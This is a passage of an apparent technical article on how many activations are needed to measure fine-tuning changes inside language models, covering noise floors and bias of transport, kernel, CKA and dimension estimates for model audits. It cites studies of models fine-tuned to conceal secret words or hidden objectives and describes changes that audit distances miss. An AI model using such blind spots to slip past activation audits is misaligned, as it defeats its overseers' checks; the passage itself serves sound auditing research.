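# How many activations are needed to measure a change inside a model: bias and sample size of transport and kernel distances

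## Activations, distances and the claims an audit makes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers transforms that list until the last layer yields a prediction. The list that one layer produces for one input at one token position is called an activation. Its length, d, is the model's width. GPT-2 Small, an early model, has a width of 768. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has a width of 4096.

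Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it refuse dangerous requests. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that define each layer's computation, and therefore its activations. Researchers call the study of these before-and-after differences model diffing. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) points out that problem behaviours such as hidden objectives typically enter a model during fine-tuning, so auditors have good reason to look for them in the difference between the two models. One check at release is not enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that providers update models under unchanged names, and cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on entirely benign data eroded a model's safety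 training.

To collect activations, the auditor chooses a layer, a token position and a set of n inputs, runs each input through both the original and the fine-tuned model, and records d numbers each time. This gives one table per model, with n rows and d columns. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used this method with 10,000 texts from a pretraining corpus, at the middle layer and the first five token positions, and averaged the differences between the models at each position. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but an automated agent given material derived from those averages did more than twice as well at naming the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

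So activation differences contain real information, but an audit often reduces the two tables to a single distance. How well that distance supports the auditor's claim depends on what the claim is.

### Five claims

An auditor might report any of the following:

- Something changed.
- It changed by this much.
- It changed more here than there, for example more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.
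- It did not change appreciably.
- The change concerns safety.

An auditor learns almost nothing from the claim that something changed, so the audit's value depends on the other four claims. A fine-tuned model differs from its original by construction, and a single prompt is usually enough to show different activations. A statistical test that rejects "no difference" therefore only confirms what the auditor already knew from the training log. An outsider who suspects a silent update could learn something from the test, but outsiders seldom have access to activations.

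Measuring how much a model changed requires a unit. Blasi Núñez and colleagues use a measure called the activation shift. They rescale all activations to the same length, take the squared difference between the old and new activations for the same prompt and position, and divide by the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model. A shift of 0 means no movement, and a shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as neutral prompts typically differ from one another. Across four models, each with twenty fine-tunes trained to conceal a secret word, the median shift on neutral prompts ranged from 0.088 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.177 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claims about the size of a change require an estimate that is close to the true value in absolute terms, and a good unit does not guarantee one.

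The same experiment also supports the comparative claim that shifts were larger on prompts from the game the models had learned to play. On those prompts, the median shifts rose to 0.300 and 0.720 for those two models, and the increase across all four models was roughly three- to fivefold. The experiment used ten prompts of each kind and four token positions per prompt, which gives forty rows of numbers for each kind but only ten independent inputs.

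*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) instead uses a ratio, dividing the change at each layer on 300 harmful prompts by the change on 300 harmless ones. It measures change as one minus the centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two models' representations match in which inputs are similar. In a three-billion-parameter model, the ratio reached 1.45 to 2.27 in layers 20 to 26, which the paper interprets as drift specific to safety. Layers 2 to 11 had ratios almost as high, from 1.20 to 2.21, but the paper dismisses these as noise because the distances behind them were tiny, below 0.035. That is a sensible reading, but it means that a ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how large both distances would be from sampling alone.

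After a routine update, a developer would most like to claim that the model did not change appreciably. A non-significant test does not establish this, because having too few activations can also produce that result. The auditor has to show that the test would probably have detected a change large enough to matter. The probability that a test detects a difference of a given size is called its power. Combining all the measurements into one number can also hide a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which tested behaviour rather than activations, fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice and found a clear shift towards self-interest and compliance with harmful requests. A single overall score would have missed this shift because only some of the measured traits moved.

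The size of a distance also cannot show that a change concerns safety. To show that, the auditor must link directions in activation space to behaviour. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) measures what share of the total activation change lies within a "safety subspace", a set of directions that stands for the model's handling of safe and unsafe content. It also reports CKA on a subsample of 64 inputs. The share needs a baseline, since a change in a random direction will fall partly inside any subspace. With 16 directions out of 4096, about 6 per cent of the length of a random change lies inside the subspace (the square root of 16/4096), so a share near that level is no evidence about safety.

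### Bias, variance and the noise floor

All of these claims are about a population value, the value a distance would have over the whole distribution of inputs. The auditor has only a plug-in estimate, which uses the sample in place of that distribution. The estimate's variance measures how much it scatters from one sample to the next. Its bias is the average difference between the estimate and the population value, and repeating the estimate at the same sample size won't reveal it. The noise floor is the value the estimate takes, through sampling alone, when there is no change to measure.

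A small example shows how large that floor can be. The arithmetic is elementary and comes from no published audit. Let the auditor measure change as the squared distance between the two models' average activations. Assume that every coordinate has variance 1, that each model runs on its own separate sample of n inputs, and that the true averages are equal, so the population value is zero. Each coordinate of a sample average then misses the truth by a random error with variance 1/n. The difference between two such averages has variance 2/n per coordinate, and the squared distance adds up d coordinates:

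average estimate when nothing changed = 2d/n

With d = 4096 and n = 500, the formula gives about 16. For three sample sizes used in the studies above, it gives 128 (64 inputs), 27 (300 inputs) and 0.8 (10,000 inputs).

The estimate varies little around that floor. If the coordinates are also independent and roughly normal, its standard deviation is √(8d)/n, or 0.36 at n = 500. An auditor who repeated the measurement with fresh inputs might get 16.1, 16.7 and 16.4, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the estimates are accurate because they agree.

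Low variance combined with large bias is common when estimating distances in many dimensions. In *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) trace the error of one widely used distance to a plug-in term with "low variance but large and slowly decaying bias". The Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of moving one distribution onto another, also has this problem. In *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport*, del Barrio, González-Sanz and colleagues (2025) review results in which the variance of the cost estimated from n samples shrinks like 1/n, while its bias, for squared distances in d ≥ 3 dimensions, can shrink as slowly as n^(−2/d).

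When there is a real change, the true squared distance in the example adds to the floor, so a true value of 1 gives an average estimate of 17.4, which is useless as a measure of the change's size. The floor also distorts comparisons. If the true values are 3 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, the estimates average 19.4 and 17.4, so a threefold difference shrinks to about 11 per cent. If both true values are 1 but the auditor found only 250 harmful prompts against 500 harmless ones, the estimates average 33.8 and 17.4, and the activations on harmful prompts appear to have moved almost twice as much.

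Detection is more reliable. The floor in this example has a known formula, so the auditor can subtract it, and a true value of 1 is then nearly three standard deviations above zero. Lowering the uncorrected floor to 1 would take 8192 inputs per model. Most distances have no such formula, so auditors must either estimate the floor by resampling or judge the result against a reference change, which is the change that a comparable but harmless fine-tune produces.

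A small sample can hide change as well as exaggerate it. A similarity score should be zero when two sets of activations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for scores such as CKA, this baseline instead grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wide models look alike when the sample is small. Pospisil and colleagues find the corresponding error in the Procrustes distance, which first rotates one set of activations to best match the other. With few inputs and many coordinates, the rotation also fits the noise, and the distance comes out too small. Such measures are a poor choice for an auditor who hopes to report that little changed, because their error makes changes look smaller.

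### Which inputs, and which kind of distance

The example assumed an independent design, with a separate sample of inputs for each model. In a paired design, both models run on the same inputs. Much of the variation between activations comes from the inputs, and pairing cancels it. If each coordinate's old and new values have a correlation of 0.95 across inputs, the error variance of the difference in averages falls from 2/n to 2(1 − 0.95)/n per coordinate, and the floor at n = 500 drops from 16.4 to 0.8. An auditor with access to both models can nearly always reuse the inputs and seldom has a good reason not to. However, comparing a model with itself on the same inputs gives a distance of exactly zero at any sample size, so that comparison can't be used to estimate the noise floor.

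The distances differ in how they treat the pairs. The Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions' average positions in a feature space defined by a kernel, treat the activations as two clouds of points and ignore which point belongs to which input. Both require shared coordinates, meaning that the 17th number in an activation has to play the same role in both models. This assumption is reasonable for light fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model inherits its coordinates from the original, but it fails for models trained separately. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small transformers that were identical except for the random seed, and found that two of them, once aligned by their outputs, represented internal concepts in coordinate frames about 90 degrees apart.

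Unlike transport and kernel distances, CKA and the Procrustes distance need paired activations and don't change when the whole activation space is rotated. This invariance makes them suitable for comparing separately trained models. In an audit of a fine-tuned model, it can be useful or misleading, because a rotation may be harmless if later layers compensate for it, or may disrupt everything downstream.

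Each family therefore misses some changes. If fine-tuning rotated all activations, CKA and Procrustes would show no change, while Wasserstein and MMD might be large. If it shuffled activations among inputs, so that every prompt produced the activation that some other prompt had produced before, Wasserstein and MMD would be zero. All four measures can miss the same change. Suppose that every harmful prompt produces an activation v and every harmless prompt produces −v, in equal numbers, and that fine-tuning swaps the two. The overall distribution of activations stays the same, and the swap is a reflection, which CKA and Procrustes also ignore. Yet the model now represents harmful requests as it used to represent harmless ones. Subtracting each input's old activation from its new one would show the full size of the swap, and so would a Wasserstein distance computed on the harmful prompts alone.

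### Effective and intrinsic dimension

Width overstates how many directions activations really use, and two different counts correct for this.

The effective dimension, or participation ratio, measures how evenly the variance is spread across directions. It is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. As Oskin explains, it equals the full dimension d when all directions vary equally and 1 when all the variance lies along a single line. In Oskin's models, which have a width of 768, it fell to about ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more in the last layer.

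One reason for such low values is that a few coordinates are enormous. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes coordinates with hundreds or thousands of times the typical magnitude, concentrated at a single token position. Such a coordinate has a huge variance once an auditor pools token positions. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1000 and the other 4095 have a standard deviation of 1, the effective dimension is 1.01. Real models can come close to this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the principal directions needed to reach 90 per cent of the variance, a related measure, and found that one was enough in the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B. Llama-3.1-8B needed 2051, although both models have a width of 4096, so width alone is a very poor guide to the effective dimension.

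In the sample-mean example, the floor depends only on the total variance. A low effective dimension therefore leaves the floor unchanged but makes individual estimates vary more around it. If the averages are roughly normal, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(2/D) times the floor, where D is the effective dimension. That is 2 per cent of the floor for D = 4096 and 45 per cent for D = 10, so when a few directions dominate, a single audit can give an estimate far above or below the floor.

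Small samples make estimates of the effective dimension too low. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) derive an approximation for the size of this error. When every coordinate is recorded, as in a language model, it simplifies to 1/estimate ≈ 1/n + 1/(true value), where n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, a true effective dimension of 200 would be estimated as about 67. Their corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as they reduced the number of sentences fed to a Llama 3 model.

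Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which a point can move while staying on the set near which the activations lie. A curve that winds through a thousand directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but may have an effective dimension in the hundreds. Conversely, the example with one enormous coordinate has an effective dimension near 1 and an intrinsic dimension of 4096. Activations can have a low intrinsic dimension because all their coordinates are functions of the same text, and the texts in a sample may differ in relatively few ways. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimated intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 38 in models with widths from 768 to 4096. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found values orders of magnitude below the width in every model it tested, with a peak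 in the middle layers.

These estimates of intrinsic dimension are less reliable than they look. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the usual estimators give values far too low when the true dimension is high. It also proves that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in the usual kinds of network, although the estimates routinely do. The paper adds that finite strings of tokens can produce only a countable set of activations, which strictly has dimension zero, so any positive estimate for a language model describes the data at some chosen scale.

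The choice of texts also affects the result. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) took 10,000 activations from Qwen3-8B and found a higher intrinsic dimension for nouns than for prepositions. When they matched the two groups for the number of distinct words and the number of examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

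Even if the low estimates of intrinsic dimension are right, an auditor needs many activations to cover the set densely. Halving the typical gap between neighbouring points in a set of intrinsic dimension k takes about 2^k times as many points, which is a factor of 32 for k = 5 and about a million for k = 20.

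## Estimating the Wasserstein distance from a sample

### A matching problem

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of equal volume with the least effort. The Wasserstein distance applies his question to two probability distributions, treating one as the sand and the other as the ditch. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich allowed the sand at one spot to be split among several destinations, so a valid plan always exists. If the effort of a move is its length to the power p, the distance W_p is the p-th root of the least average effort. W₁ uses plain length and W₂ uses squared length.

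The Wasserstein distance is simpler to compute when both samples have the same number of points, n. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical optimal transport*, explain that some one-to-one matching then has a total squared distance at least as low as that of any plan that splits points. To compute W₂ exactly for the two samples, the auditor fills an n × n table with the squared distances between old and new activations, uses a solver to find the matching with the lowest total, divides that total by n and takes the square root. Standard solvers need time that grows roughly as n³, so this is practical for a few thousand activations per model but not for a million.

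Suppose three inputs have one-coordinate activations of 0, 4 and 10 in the original model and 5, 1 and 12 in the fine-tuned one. The best matching pairs 0 with 1, 4 with 5, and 10 with 12. The squared distances between these pairs are 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, so W₂ is about 1.4. The three inputs' activations moved by 5, 3 and 2, which gives a root mean square of about 3.6. W₂ is smaller because the matching ignores which input produced which activation.

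On average, the plug-in estimate of W₁ or squared W₂ is at least as large as the population value. Kantorovich showed that the minimum transport cost equals the maximum over a certain family of averages. Each average is correct in expectation when computed from a sample, but the largest tends to be one that is too high by chance. This argument only requires each sample to represent its own distribution, so it holds for both paired and independent designs.

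### Why the error shrinks so slowly

The size of the upward error depends on how far a sample lies from the distribution that produced it. Suppose that activations are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube of side 1, which is divided into 2n equal cells of side (2n)^(−1/d). A sample of n points can occupy at most n cells, so at least half the cells are empty, and they hold at least half of the distribution's mass. A fixed share of that mass is about a cell's width from the nearest sample point (up to a factor that depends on d). All of it has to be moved to sample points, so the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the distribution is at least a constant times n^(−1/d). Chewi and colleagues prove this bound for any n points, so choosing the inputs cleverly can't avoid it.

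A second argument shows that the error is no worse than this rate. Cut the cube into halves along every coordinate, then cut each piece again, and so on. After j rounds there are 2^(dj) cells of side 2^(−j). Within each cell, match as much of the sample's mass to the distribution's mass as possible, and send the excess to neighbouring cells. The excess exists because a random sample puts slightly too many points in some cells and too few in others. Added up over all the cells, it is about √(2^(dj)/n), and it has to travel about 2^(−j). The cost of round j is therefore roughly

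2^(−j) × √(2^(dj)/n) = 2^(j(d/2 − 1)) / √n

In one dimension, each round of cutting adds less error than the one before, so most of the error comes from the coarse cells and the total shrinks like n^(−1/2). In three or more dimensions, each round adds more, and the finest cells contribute the most. The auditor can stop cutting once a cell holds about one sample point, when the number of cells after j rounds, 2^(dj), is about n. The remaining error is about the side of one cell, n^(−1/d).

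Richard Dudley established this rate for W₁ in 1969. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) extended the upper bound to other powers p and to distributions without a bounded range. In high dimensions, its bound for W₂ requires only slightly more than a finite variance, so heavy tails that meet this condition don't change the exponent. They do increase the constant that multiplies the rate, because it grows with the size of the largest activations, and language models often have a few very large coordinates.

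The error of a sample average shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, whereas the error of the estimated Wasserstein distance shrinks like n^(−1/d). With d = 4096, halving that error would take 2^4096 (a 1,234-digit number) times as much data. Going from 500 inputs to 5,000 would reduce the error by about 0.06 per cent.

### Intrinsic dimension in place of width

These figures assume that activations spread through all 4096 dimensions. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, replaced d with the distribution's own dimension. They count the balls of diameter ε needed to cover nearly all of the mass. If the count grows like ε^(−k) as ε shrinks, the distribution has dimension k, and the error shrinks like n^(−1/k), however many coordinates each activation has. For a smooth k-dimensional surface inside a larger space,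 this dimension is k. The result for W₂ requires k above 4.

Halving the error therefore takes 2^k times as much data, as does halving the gap between neighbouring activations. That is about 1,000 times as much for k = 10 and a million times as much for k = 20. The published estimates of k for language models range from 5 to 38 and may well be too low, so an auditor can't assume that k is near 5.

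Weed and Bach also show that the rate can change as the sample grows. If activations lie within a small distance ε of a k-dimensional surface but fill all 4096 dimensions at finer scales, the error follows the faster k-dimensional rate until n reaches about (3ε)^(−k), with lengths scaled so that the distribution has diameter 1. For k = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is about 170 million inputs, far more than any audit uses. In practice, the rate therefore depends only on the intrinsic dimension at scales the sample can resolve.

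Tight clusters have a similar effect. When the distribution consists of m small clusters, the error in squared W₂ at first shrinks like √(m/n), whatever the width, then shrinks more slowly once the sample is large enough for the structure inside the clusters to matter. An estimate that settles quickly between 500 and 2,000 inputs therefore may not keep improving at that pace.

These theorems describe how fast the error falls but are little use for calculating its size. In the example with k = 10, the constant in the bound on squared W₂ is nearly 1,500, although the squared distance cannot exceed 1. To find the error's size, an auditor has to measure it or calculate it for a specific distribution.

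### What better estimators can and cannot do

Another method might estimate the distance from a sample better than the plug-in estimate does. Statisticians study this possibility with minimax lower bounds, which limit how well any method can perform on its worst-case distribution. *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) was, by its own account, the first study of such bounds for estimating a distribution with error measured in Wasserstein distance.

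Chewi and colleagues show where the limit comes from with a construction. They place 2n possible activations on a grid, group them into n pairs, and make one point in each pair more likely than the other, in the ratio 5 to 3. A sample of n activations contains about one observation per pair, which is too few to tell reliably which point is more likely. Any method therefore gets a sizeable share of the pairs wrong, and each mistake puts mass at least one grid spacing, (2n)^(−1/d), away from where it belongs. The error of the best possible method is at least one sixteenth of that spacing.

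Estimating the Wasserstein distance is in general hardly easier than estimating a whole distribution, even though an auditor needs only that one number. *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric* (2019) shows this with two families of distributions that lie at different distances from a reference but produce samples that no method can tell apart. Manole and Niles-Weed (2021) review this and related work in *Sharp Convergence Rates for Empirical Optimal Transport with Smooth Costs* and conclude that, without further assumptions, no estimator improves on n^(−1/d) by more than logarithmic factors.

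Assuming that the distribution is smooth can reduce the error. If its density has s well-behaved derivatives, a method that smooths the sample can estimate the distribution with an error of n^(−(s+1)/(d+2s)), as Chewi and colleagues prove for W₁ in a simplified setting. Reaching even n^(−1/4) would require 2,046 such derivatives when d = 4096, and 8 when d = 20. Nobody has shown that a language model's activations have densities this smooth, and an auditor couldn't check it from a few thousand inputs. Other approaches change the distance itself, for example by adding an entropy term or by averaging over one-dimensional projections.

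The estimate also converges faster when the two distributions are a clear distance apart. Manole and Niles-Weed show that the error for W₂ then shrinks like n^(−2/d), and that the rate n^(−1/d) applies only when the distributions are equal or nearly so.

Their example of a pure shift explains the difference. Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector z to every activation, so that the true squared distance is ‖z‖². To bound the estimate, match each sampled old activation x to a nearby point x′ of the full original distribution, and then shift x′ to x′ + z. The squared length of the move is

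‖x − (x′ + z)‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z·(x − x′) + ‖x − x′‖²

The middle term averages to zero over repeated samples. The last term averages to the squared distance between the sample and its own distribution, which is the square of n^(−1/d). The squared sampling error therefore adds to the squared true distance. If W is the true distance and F is the floor, meaning the estimate when W is zero, then the estimate is at most about √(W² + F²). When W is much larger than F, this bound exceeds W by only about F²/(2W).

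In the table below, the "nearly equal" entries use the rate n^(−1/k) and the "far apart" entries use n^(−2/k). Manole and Niles-Weed prove the faster rate when k is the number of coordinates, and we assume in the table that it also holds when k is the intrinsic dimension.

| Intrinsic dimension k | Data needed to halve the error in W₂, nearly equal | Data needed to halve the error in W₂, far apart | Error left after ten times the data, nearly equal |
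|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 6 times | 63% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 32 times | 79% |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 1,024 times | 89% |
| 38 | about 270 billion times | about 520,000 times | 94% |

The "nearly equal" column usually applies to an audit of a light fine-tune, because the change is small compared with the spacing between sampled activations. The faster rate never applies to W₁. del Barrio and colleagues describe a more favourable case, in which the difficulty of the estimate depends on the simpler of the two distributions. That would help when comparing activations with a few fixed points, but the activation distributions of a model and its fine-tune are likely to be about equally complex.

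### Two samples from the same Gaussian

The floor can be calculated directly for one simple distribution. The calculation here, which does not come from a published audit, assumes that activations follow a standard Gaussian distribution with d = 4096 independent coordinates of variance 1. It also assumes that fine-tuning changed nothing, so the true distance is zero. The auditor runs each model on a separate sample of n = 1,000 inputs.

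Write x for the activations in one sample and y for those in the other. For any matching, the average squared length is

average of ‖x‖² + average of ‖y‖² − 2 × average of x·y over matched pairs

The first two terms add up to about 2d and don't depend on the matching. A good matching can only lower the cost by pairing activations whose inner product x·y is large. For a given x, its inner products with the 1,000 candidates are independent normal values with a standard deviation of about √d. The largest of n such values is, on average, at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero. Even if every x could have its favourite partner, and several could share the same one, the average inner product would be at most √(2d ln n). Therefore

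average squared estimate ≥ 2d × (1 − √(2 ln n / d))

For n = 1,000 and d = 4096, the factor in brackets is 0.942, so the squared estimate averages between 7,716 and 8,192. The estimate of W₂ is then between 87.8 and 90.5, although the true distance is zero and a typical activation has length 64. Independent vectors are almost perpendicular in this many dimensions, and each activation in one sample is nearly as far from its best match in the other sample as from any other activation there.

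More data would hardly lower the squared estimate. With a million inputs per model, it would still be above 91 per cent of 2d, and bringing it down to half of 2d would take more than 10^222 inputs.

The estimate, like the distance between sample averages, varies very little around its floor. A standard inequality for Gaussian data bounds the standard deviation of W₂ here by √(2/n), or 0.045, so an auditor would almost never see a squared estimate below 90% of 2d.

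Real activations don't vary equally in all directions. The same argument works for a Gaussian with any covariance if 2d becomes twice the total variance and d inside the square root becomes the effective dimension D:

average squared estimate ≥ 2 × total variance × (1 − √(2 ln n / D))

With n = 1,000 and D = 70, roughly the value Oskin found in the last layer of small transformers, the floor is at least 56 per cent of twice the total variance. With D = 10, as in their middle layers, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. A low effective dimension can make the floor much lower, but this bound can't establish how low.

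Suppose that fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same vector of length 10. The best matching stays the same, because a common shift changes the total squared distance of every matching by the same amount. The average squared estimate rises by 100, and the estimate of W₂ rises by about 0.55. The auditor reports about 89 when the true distance is 10. They could still detect the shift if they know the floor, because 0.55 is at least twelve standard deviations.

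Comparing the two average activations would detect the shift far more easily still. The squared distance between the averages has a floor of 8.2 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and the shift adds the same 100 to it. Chewi and colleagues attribute this weakness of Wasserstein tests to their breadth. A test designed to detect every possible difference between two distributions has little power against any particular one. A test of the averages is more powerful against shifts because it is sensitive only to them.

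Some changes reduce the estimate. Suppose that fine-tuning shrinks every activation by 10 per cent. The true W₂ is 6.4, but the new activations are shorter and therefore closer to all the old ones, including those they don't correspond to. The estimate falls to between 83.6 and 86.1, below its value when nothing has changed. If every new activation collapses to zero, the squared estimate is about 4,096, roughly half the value for an exact copy of the original model. An auditor who treats only unusually large distances as evidence of change would miss both changes.

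Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, found the same reversal with images. They studied image generators whose training is supposed to minimise a Wasserstein distance to real data. Batches from a perfect generator, which returned real samples from the dataset, were significantly farther from batches of real data than batches from a generator that returned only cluster centres. They recommend strictly distinguishing the distance between two batches from the distance between the underlying distributions, and conclude that estimating the latter would require prohibitively large batches.

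### What the paired design measures

The Wasserstein distance is computed without using which activations belong together, but a paired design still affects the result because it gives each new activation one old activation that is probably very close to it.

Let xᵢ be the old activation for input i, let yᵢ be the new one, and let uᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ be its displacement. Let g be the smallest gap between any two old activations, and suppose that every displacement is shorter than g/2. For any other input j, the triangle inequality gives

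‖xⱼ − yᵢ‖ ≥ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ − ‖uᵢ‖ > g − g/2 = g/2 > ‖uᵢ‖

So the old activation nearest to yᵢ is always xᵢ. Matching each input with itself pairs every new activation with its nearest old one, so no other matching has a smaller total squared distance. The estimate of W₂ is therefore exactly the root mean square of the displacements. If some inputs share the same old activation, as happens when the same token opens several texts, the result still holds with g as the smallest gap between distinct activations.

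Fairly large displacements can meet this condition. Among 1,000 activations from the Gaussian above, the smallest gap is about 86, so every displacement up to about 43, or two thirds of the length of a typical activation, meets it. The median shifts that Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured on neutral prompts correspond to displacements of about 30 to 42 per cent of the typical spread between prompts. If the gaps between their activations varied as little as in the Gaussian example, these displacements would meet the condition too. Real activations cluster more, so some matches would probably change.

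The root mean square displacement is a valid measure of change. It averages one number per input, so its sampling error doesn't depend on the width as a matching's does, and computing it takes no solver. But it estimates an upper bound on the population Wasserstein distance, which may be much lower. Pairing each input's old and new activations is one valid plan for moving the old distribution onto the new one, while the Wasserstein distance uses the plan with the smallest root mean square displacement. For example, suppose the activations follow a standard Gaussian and a fine-tune rotates them all by 20 degrees. A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so the population distance is zero, but each activation moves by about 22, and the paired estimate stays at about 22 however many inputs an auditor collects.

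The table compares the two designs for the Gaussian example, with d = 4096 and n = 1,000. The ranges in the last column are bounds on the average estimate.

| What fine-tuning does | Population W₂ | Paired estimate | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 87.8–90.5 |
| Shifts all activations by one vector of length 10 | 10 | 10 | 88.4–91.1 |
| Shrinks all activations by 10% | 6.4 | 6.4 | 83.6–86.1 |
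| Rotates all activations by 20 degrees | 0 | 22.2 | 87.8–90.5 |

The estimate mostly reflects the spread of the activations in the independent design and the average movement per input in the paired design. Readers therefore can't interpret a published Wasserstein distance between two models without knowing which design was used. Even two paired estimates may not be comparable if their sample sizes differ. As the number of inputs grows, the gaps between activations narrow, and some matchings give a smaller root mean square distance than matching each input's two activations to each other. The estimate then starts to fall from the root mean square displacement towards the population distance.

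### A measured floor in two language models

*Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (Quemy, 2026) measures the floor on real activations. It compares successive layers of one model rather than a model before and after fine-tuning, but the estimation problem is the same. Quemy tested whether each layer moves the cloud of token activations to its new position with the smallest possible mean squared displacement. The efficiency of a layer is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two clouds divided by the mean squared distance that the tokens moved. An efficiency of 1 means that no other pairing of starting and ending positions would have given a smaller mean squared distance.

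Quemy used Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers, and Pythia-410m, which has 24. In the main measurements, each point was one vocabulary token's activation, averaged over all its occurrences in a Wikipedia corpus. Quemy projected the points onto 16 dimensions because of the n^(−1/d) rate, drew 4,000 tokens at one layer and an independent 4,000 at the next, and solved the matching exactly.

This question required independent samples. With the same tokens on both sides, small movements would have satisfied the half-gap condition, so the best matching would have been the network's own pairing and the efficiency would have been 1, whatever its true value. However, independent samples added a sampling floor to the numerator. Quemy measured this floor as the matching cost between two independent samples from the same layer, subtracted it, and treated a transition between layers as unresolvable if the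 floor exceeded 30 per cent of the movement.

After removing the shift of the whole cloud, Quemy could judge 4 of the 12 transitions in Pythia-160m and 5 of the 24 in Pythia-410m. In the three transitions between layers 4 and 7 of the smaller model, the floor was 2.5 to 2.9 times as large as the remaining movement. Quemy could resolve the middle of the network only by treating several layers as one step. From layer 3 to layer 9 of the smaller model, the floor was 8 per cent of the accumulated movement.

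Subtracting the floor doesn't remove all of the error. Several corrected efficiencies were above 1, though the true value cannot exceed 1, and one reached 1.24. The Gaussian example suggests that one reason is that the result depends on which model's floor is subtracted. If fine-tuning shrinks all activations by 10 per cent, the true squared distance is 41, but subtracting the new model's floor leaves about 750 and subtracting the old model's floor leaves about −750. Quemy used the floor of the later layer and checked the procedure on a pure shift and a uniform expansion, for which the correct efficiency is 1. At the resolvable transitions, the readings for movement without the common shift ranged from 0.92 to 1.13, and Quemy puts the precision at 10 to 15 per cent.

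A larger sample would have made few of the remaining transitions measurable. If the points fill all 16 dimensions, the squared floor shrinks like n^(−1/8). In the transition from layer 1 to layer 2 of Pythia-160m, the floor was 51 per cent of the movement. Reducing it to the 30 per cent limit would take about 280,000 tokens per sample, but the corpus contained only 25,268 distinct tokens. The worst transition would need about 300 billion. A fine-tune that moves activations no further than those middle layers do would be just as hard to measure with independent samples of 4,000, even after a projection from 768 dimensions to 16.

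## Entropic, sliced and Gromov-Wasserstein distances

No method can reliably estimate the Wasserstein distance from a few thousand points in many dimensions, so statisticians have also tried other distances. Entropic transport blurs the matching between old and new activations. Sliced transport compares the activations along one random direction at a time. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares how the activations are spaced within each model. Entropic and sliced estimates can converge much faster than estimates of the Wasserstein distance, but they respond to different changes, so faster convergence doesn't by itself make them better for an audit.

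### Blurring the matching

An exact matching sends each old activation to a single new one. Entropic transport lets a plan spread each old activation over many new ones, and adds a penalty when the plan is too concentrated:

entropic cost = average squared distance moved + ε × KL(plan, independent plan)

The independent plan sends an equal share of each old activation to every new one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the chosen plan is from the independent one. It is 0 for the independent plan and ln n for a one-to-one matching of n activations, or 6.9 for n = 1,000. The regularisation strength ε is the weight on the KL penalty. The best plan is close to the exact matching when ε is near zero and close to the independent plan when ε is very large.

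Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the best plan by repeated rescaling. It keeps one number f(x) for each old activation x and one number g(y) for each new activation y, and gives each pair the weight

exp((f(x) + g(y) − ‖x − y‖²)/ε) / n²

The solver first adjusts every f so that the weights leaving each old activation add up to 1/n. It then adjusts every g so that the weights arriving at each new activation do the same. The second step slightly upsets the totals from the first, so the solver alternates until both hold. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, write each adjustment as a "soft minimum":

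f(x) = −ε × ln(average over y of exp((g(y) − ‖x − y‖²)/ε))

As ε shrinks, this becomes the ordinary minimum of ‖x − y‖² − g(y). One round takes about n² operations, while an exact solver needs roughly n³ in total. Feydy and colleagues run the method on batches of a million points.

The entropic cost is positive even when the two distributions are equal and the data are unlimited. Leaving every activation in place involves no movement but incurs the full penalty, which is ε ln n for a sample of n activations. Spreading each activation over several destinations lowers the penalty but requires movement, so the minimum total is above zero. Feydy and colleagues also show that the distribution with the lowest entropic cost to a target is a shrunken version of the target. An auditor who used the raw cost could therefore rank a model with partly collapsed activations as closer to the original than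 an exact copy.

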